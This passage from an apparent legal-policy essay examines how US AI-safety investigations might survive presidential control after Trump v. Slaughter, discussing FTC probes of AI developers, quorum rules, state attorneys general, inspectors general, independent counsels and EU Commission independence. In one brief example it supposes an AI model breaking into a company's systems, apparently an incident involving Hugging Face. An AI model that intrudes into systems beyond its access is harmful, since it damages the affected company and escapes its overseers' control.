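| Member of a new AI commission that writes rules or sues companies | Almost certainly |
| Member of a body that only investigates and reports | Unsettled |
| Career investigator | Not under civil service law, though the government may argue that the Constitution overrides it |
| Federal Reserve governor | No, only for cause, after notice and a hearing |
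| State attorney general | No |

### A body that only investigates

The third row of the table matters most for a safety inquiry. Roberts called both investigating and prosecuting "quintessentially executive" in one part of his opinion. In another, he recalled that the Court had once said powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might only help Congress make laws. He added that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work.

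An AI accident board might fit that description if it had no power to write rules, impose penalties or sue, and sent its findings to Congress. But it would need the power to compel companies to hand over records, and a court might see that as carrying out a law against private parties. The dissenters listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but regulates nobody, among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. Trump had already dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board in May 2025.

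Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by putting the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The president appoints GAO's head for a fifteen-year term but can't remove him. The board would have to leave penalties to another body, but it doesn't much need that power to investigate causes.

Drafters should also plan for the Supreme Court striking down a removal protection. When it does so, the Court usually leaves the agency's other powers intact, so the president gains control of them. An AI statute could transfer some of those powers to career staff or to the states if that happens. Abolishing the agency in that case would be a mistake, because a president who disliked its investigations could then end them by winning a lawsuit.

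### What new leaders do with old cases

The most sweeping recent change came at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders and has a single director. Since a 2020 Supreme Court decision, presidents have been able to fire the director at will, and Trump did so on February 1, 2025. A week later the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop pending investigations, open no new ones and halt examinations of companies. Over the next few months the Bureau dropped more than a dozen lawsuits.

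Change at the FTC was more selective. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden, but the FTC doesn't appear to have published a list of those it reviewed or closed. The investigation of OpenAI may have been among them. In July 2023 the FTC had sent the company a twenty-page demand for information, including whether ChatGPT had harmed people by making false statements about them. No public outcome seems to have followed. Staff may have found nothing, new leaders may have closed the case, or it may have become part of the 2026 probe.

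By contrast, the FTC's reversal of its order against Rytr, the company with the AI writing tool, was public. The original 2024 complaint alleged that some subscribers had used the tool to produce tens of thousands of reviews. When the Commission set the order aside in December 2025, it cited the Action Plan and explained why it thought the complaint had failed to show a violation. Critics can compare that explanation with the complaint because the case had ended in a public order. If the new leaders had inherited an open investigation instead, they could have closed it without telling anyone.

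New leaders also open cases, as the FTC's demand to Media Matters showed. The judge who blocked it relied partly on hostile remarks that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, and people he later hired had made about the group. The FTC withdrew the demand two months before the *Slaughter* decision, which would not have helped the agency defend it. A president may now fire commissioners who refuse to investigate a critic, but the First Amendment still forbids a retaliatory investigation.

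That defense has its limits, because a developer might suspect retaliation without being able to prove it, whereas Media Matters could point to public remarks. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried in a separate opinion about what a president could do with several agencies at once. A company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that Gorsuch's answer was to return the agencies' legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the courts, but that would still leave investigations with the president.

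### The chair's second job

In early October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force. They are Ferguson; Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Ferguson and Clayton head the group, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has no budget or statutory authority. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others.

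Ferguson was already running the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. He had also attended the signing of a one-page safety accord between Trump and several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A chair who needs the companies' cooperation in one job might go easier on them in the other, or might use the investigation to get that cooperation.

There is no public evidence that he did either. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic ten days after the announcement, so signing the accord evidently didn't protect them. But if the FTC quietly closes the probe next year, people may suspect that the White House wanted something else from the companies. Ferguson could reduce the suspicion by leaving decisions about the probe to another commissioner, though that would help less than it once did because Trump can now fire any of them.

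### The case for elected control

The administration argues that enforcement is more accountable when an elected president controls it. In February 2025 Trump issued an order, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies", that required independent agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and submit major rules for its review. Roberts made the constitutional version of the argument in *Slaughter*, writing that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

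The argument has some force, because nobody votes for an FTC commissioner and few people could name one. Roberts also observed that insulating an agency from the president doesn't insulate it from politics, because members of Congress gain influence over it instead. That fits the research on politically connected companies and the SEC. If someone is going to pressure investigators, it may be better for the president to do it than a subcommittee chair, because the whole country watches the president.

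Voters can judge a president's influence over investigations only if they know about it. Most SEC investigations stay secret for years or forever, and a decision not to open one is even less visible. A president who publicly tells the FTC to go easy on AI startups is accountable for it at the next election. But if an aide phones the chair about a particular company, voters don't find out and can't hold anyone responsible.

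A statute could let the president set enforcement priorities in a published document but require any White House message about a named company to go into the case file, where an inspector or a later Congress could read it. Officials could still evade the rule by making unrecorded phone calls, but they would be breaking the law.

### Quorums and supermajorities

Congress can still regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests two kinds of rule. A quorum requirement would stop an agency from acting with too few members, which would give the Senate some leverage when it considers nominees. Under a supermajority requirement, the president's party would need at least one vote from the minority.

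Both would have protected Media Matters better than the FTC's own rules did, but they are worse at preventing neglect. Bednar points out that a president can break a quorum by firing members. In January 2025, Trump dismissed one member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases until December. A president who wanted no AI investigations could do the same to a commission that needed four votes to open one, and it could then be paralyzed for a long time, as the FEC has been.

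The labor board's regional staff kept investigating charges during those months because they didn't need the board's vote to do so. An AI statute could likewise let staff open inquiries and issue subpoenas whenever the commission lacked a quorum, so that emptying the seats would give staff more freedom to investigate.

A supermajority would be more useful for a few sensitive demands. Congress could require a vote from a minority-party member before an agency demanded records from a news organization, an advocacy group or an outside evaluator. If there were no minority members left, the agency couldn't send those demands, which seems an acceptable drawback. Ordinary demands to developers would not need the extra vote.

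### Duties to act and reasons for refusing

A legal duty to investigate should outlast an election, because a new president can fire a commissioner but can't repeal a statute. But recent cases have made such duties harder to enforce. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued because immigration officials were not arresting everyone the law said they "shall" arrest. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the states lacked standing. Roberts cited the case in *Slaughter* to support the executive's freedom to decide how aggressively to pursue violations.

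The *Texas* opinion left room for Congress to define an injury and say who may sue over it. An AI law should do both. For example, it could provide that if a model breaks into a company's systems and the agency misses its deadline for deciding whether to investigate, the company has suffered a legal injury. That provision would have covered Hugging Face. A court might still object, but the company's claim would be stronger than one based on a general interest in seeing the law enforced.

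The duty also has to be specific. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. Employees and consumer groups ran into this problem when they challenged the shutdown of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A trial judge ordered the Bureau to keep operating, but in August 2025 an appeals panel ruled against them, partly because they were attacking an overall plan and not a particular decision. The full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case. A duty to "decide on each signed complaint within thirty days" would be much easier to enforce against a hostile administration than a duty to "supervise frontier developers," which would be nearly impossible to enforce.

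Published reasons for refusing to investigate offer more protection once the officials who wrote them have left office. New leaders can satisfy the requirement to publish with a paragraph about limited resources. But the federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, longer than a presidential term, so a successor who found a 2027 refusal unconvincing could still reopen the case in 2029. The successor would also need the evidence, so an order to preserve records should remain in force until the time limit expires, even if the agency closes the case.

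### States and congressional committees

State attorneys general are the most dependable backup, since no president can dismiss them and voters don't replace them all at once. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Capital One, alleging that the bank had cost savers more than $2 billion in interest by steering them away from a better account. The Bureau dropped the case in February, after its leadership changed. In May, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the bank over the same accounts.

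New York could do this partly because the federal lawsuit was public. If the Bureau had dropped the investigation while it was still confidential, James might never have heard of it. When a federal AI agency closes a case, it should have to offer its evidence to interested states under the same confidentiality rules. Congress could also preempt the states' authority, which would prevent duplicate investigations but also remove the states as a backup to the federal agency.

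Congressional committees can investigate without the executive branch's permission. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which arose from a Senate inquiry into an attorney general's failure to prosecute corruption, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can compel private citizens to testify if it is considering legislation. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company, so it doesn't have to rely on the Justice Department, which prosecutes criminal contempt of Congress.

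The Senate used this power against Backpage, a classified advertising site that investigators linked to sex trafficking. A subcommittee subpoenaed the company's internal records in October 2015. Backpage refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in court. A judge ordered the company to comply that August. The subcommittee's report, published in January 2017, described how Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. The process took fifteen months from subpoena to report, which is slow for an AI incident but not much slower than many agency investigations.

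A committee can't impose penalties and rarely has staff who can read a model's logs. More importantly, the majority normally decides whom to subpoena, so a president whose party controls both chambers has little to fear from them. If the other party controlled either chamber, its committees could demand the records the FTC has been collecting and ask Ferguson under oath what he discussed with the White House. They could also use subpoenas to embarrass companies that had supported the president.

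### The watchdogs' own jobs

Inspectors general audit federal agencies from the inside. On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about seventeen of them by email. They included the inspectors general of the Transportation and Labor departments, whose offices had exposed weaknesses at NHTSA and OSHA. He did not give Congress the thirty days' notice, with detailed reasons for each dismissal, that the law required.

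Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that the firings had broken the law but declined to reinstate anyone. She reasoned that Trump could give Congress the required notice and fire them again a month later. The notice might at least have given Congress time to object. After *Slaughter*, the administration may argue that the notice requirement is unconstitutional.

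An inspector general is therefore a poor last resort for someone whose complaint an AI agency has rejected. The office is still a useful place to go first, because its staff know the agency and can read confidential files. At the FTC, the commissioners appoint the inspector general and can dismiss one only by a two-thirds vote, which is little protection when they all belong to one party. A statute that lets an inspector general order an inquiry should automatically send the complaint to GAO or a court if the post is vacant or the president has just fired the inspector general.

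### Counsel chosen by judges

Congress once tried to remove the most sensitive investigations from the president's control. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate burglary. Congress responded with the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, which created a procedure for handling allegations that the president, cabinet members or certain other senior officials had committed crimes.

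| Stage | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Specific information from a credible source that a covered official may have committed a federal crime |
| Preliminary inquiry | Up to 90 days, during which the attorney general could not issue subpoenas or use a grand jury |
| Decision | If there were reasonable grounds for further investigation, the attorney general had to ask a panel of three judges for an independent counsel |
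| Appointment | The judges chose the counsel and defined what the counsel could investigate |
| Removal | Only the attorney general could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity |

The ban on subpoenas limited the evidence an attorney general could gather. This made it hard to conclude that an allegation was baseless, so doubtful cases tended to go to the judges. A majority of either party's members on a congressional judiciary committee could also request an appointment. The attorney general didn't have to grant the request but had to answer it in writing.

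About twenty independent counsels served under the law. Lawrence Walsh spent almost seven years and roughly $47 million investigating the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted money to rebels in Nicaragua. He charged fourteen people and won eleven convictions, but appeals courts overturned two and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people. Kenneth Starr first investigated Bill Clinton's investment in an Arkansas property company called Whitewater, and later Clinton's affair with an intern. Starr and his successors spent more than $70 million. Many of the other counsels brought no charges.

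Critics said a prosecutor with one target and no fixed budget would never want to stop. The law also left the attorney general discretion over whether to seek a counsel. In 1997, against the advice of the FBI's director, Attorney General Janet Reno refused to seek one to investigate allegations about fundraising by Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, and no court could review her decision. By 1999 both parties had suffered under the law. Reno and Starr both advised Congress against renewing it, and it lapsed that June.

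An AI version would be narrower, applying only when the official responsible for opening an inquiry had a financial or political tie to the developer. Judges could then choose a lawyer to decide whether to open it. The 90-day inquiry would be too slow for an incident in which logs are disappearing, so 30 days would be better, with an immediate order to preserve records. The lawyer should have a fixed budget and hand the case back once someone without a conflict could take over.

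The Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), by seven votes to one. The *Slaughter* majority did not overrule that decision, but Roberts quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent from it, and his reasoning about subordinates is hard to reconcile with a prosecutor whom the president can't fire. Courts would be more likely to uphold protection from firing for a lawyer who could only decide whether to open a civil inquiry than for one who could prosecute, but Congress still shouldn't make that protection its main safeguard.

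### Independence by treaty

The European Commission's independence comes from the EU's treaties, which forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government and can be changed only if all 27 member states agree. A national leader who wins an election can't replace the country's commissioner in the middle of the five-year term. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast. The Commission's president can make an individual commissioner resign.

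The AI Office has limited protection from political change because it is part of the Commission's staff. Its officials answer to the commissioners, who could take a case away from them or cut their budget if priorities changed. The AI Act does not give the office a right to investigate over the commissioners' objections.

Governments can also apply pressure through nominations. Each one nominates a commissioner, so a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason to please the government at home. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had overseen much of the EU's technology policy, resigned in September 2024, saying that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked France to withdraw his name for the next term. France has its own frontier developer, Mistral. In November 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding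 rules for the models underlying AI products. An inquiry into Mistral would test the Commission's independence more than one into an American company.

American companies have a powerful government behind them as well. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when, according to press reports, the EU trade commissioner objected because of negotiations with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trump threatened trade measures in response, and did so again after the Google fine of July 2026. In December 2025 the US government barred Breton from entering the country, accusing him of pressuring American platforms to censor speech. He had been out of office for more than a year, so officials now considering a case against OpenAI or Anthropic know that they could face consequences even after they leave office.
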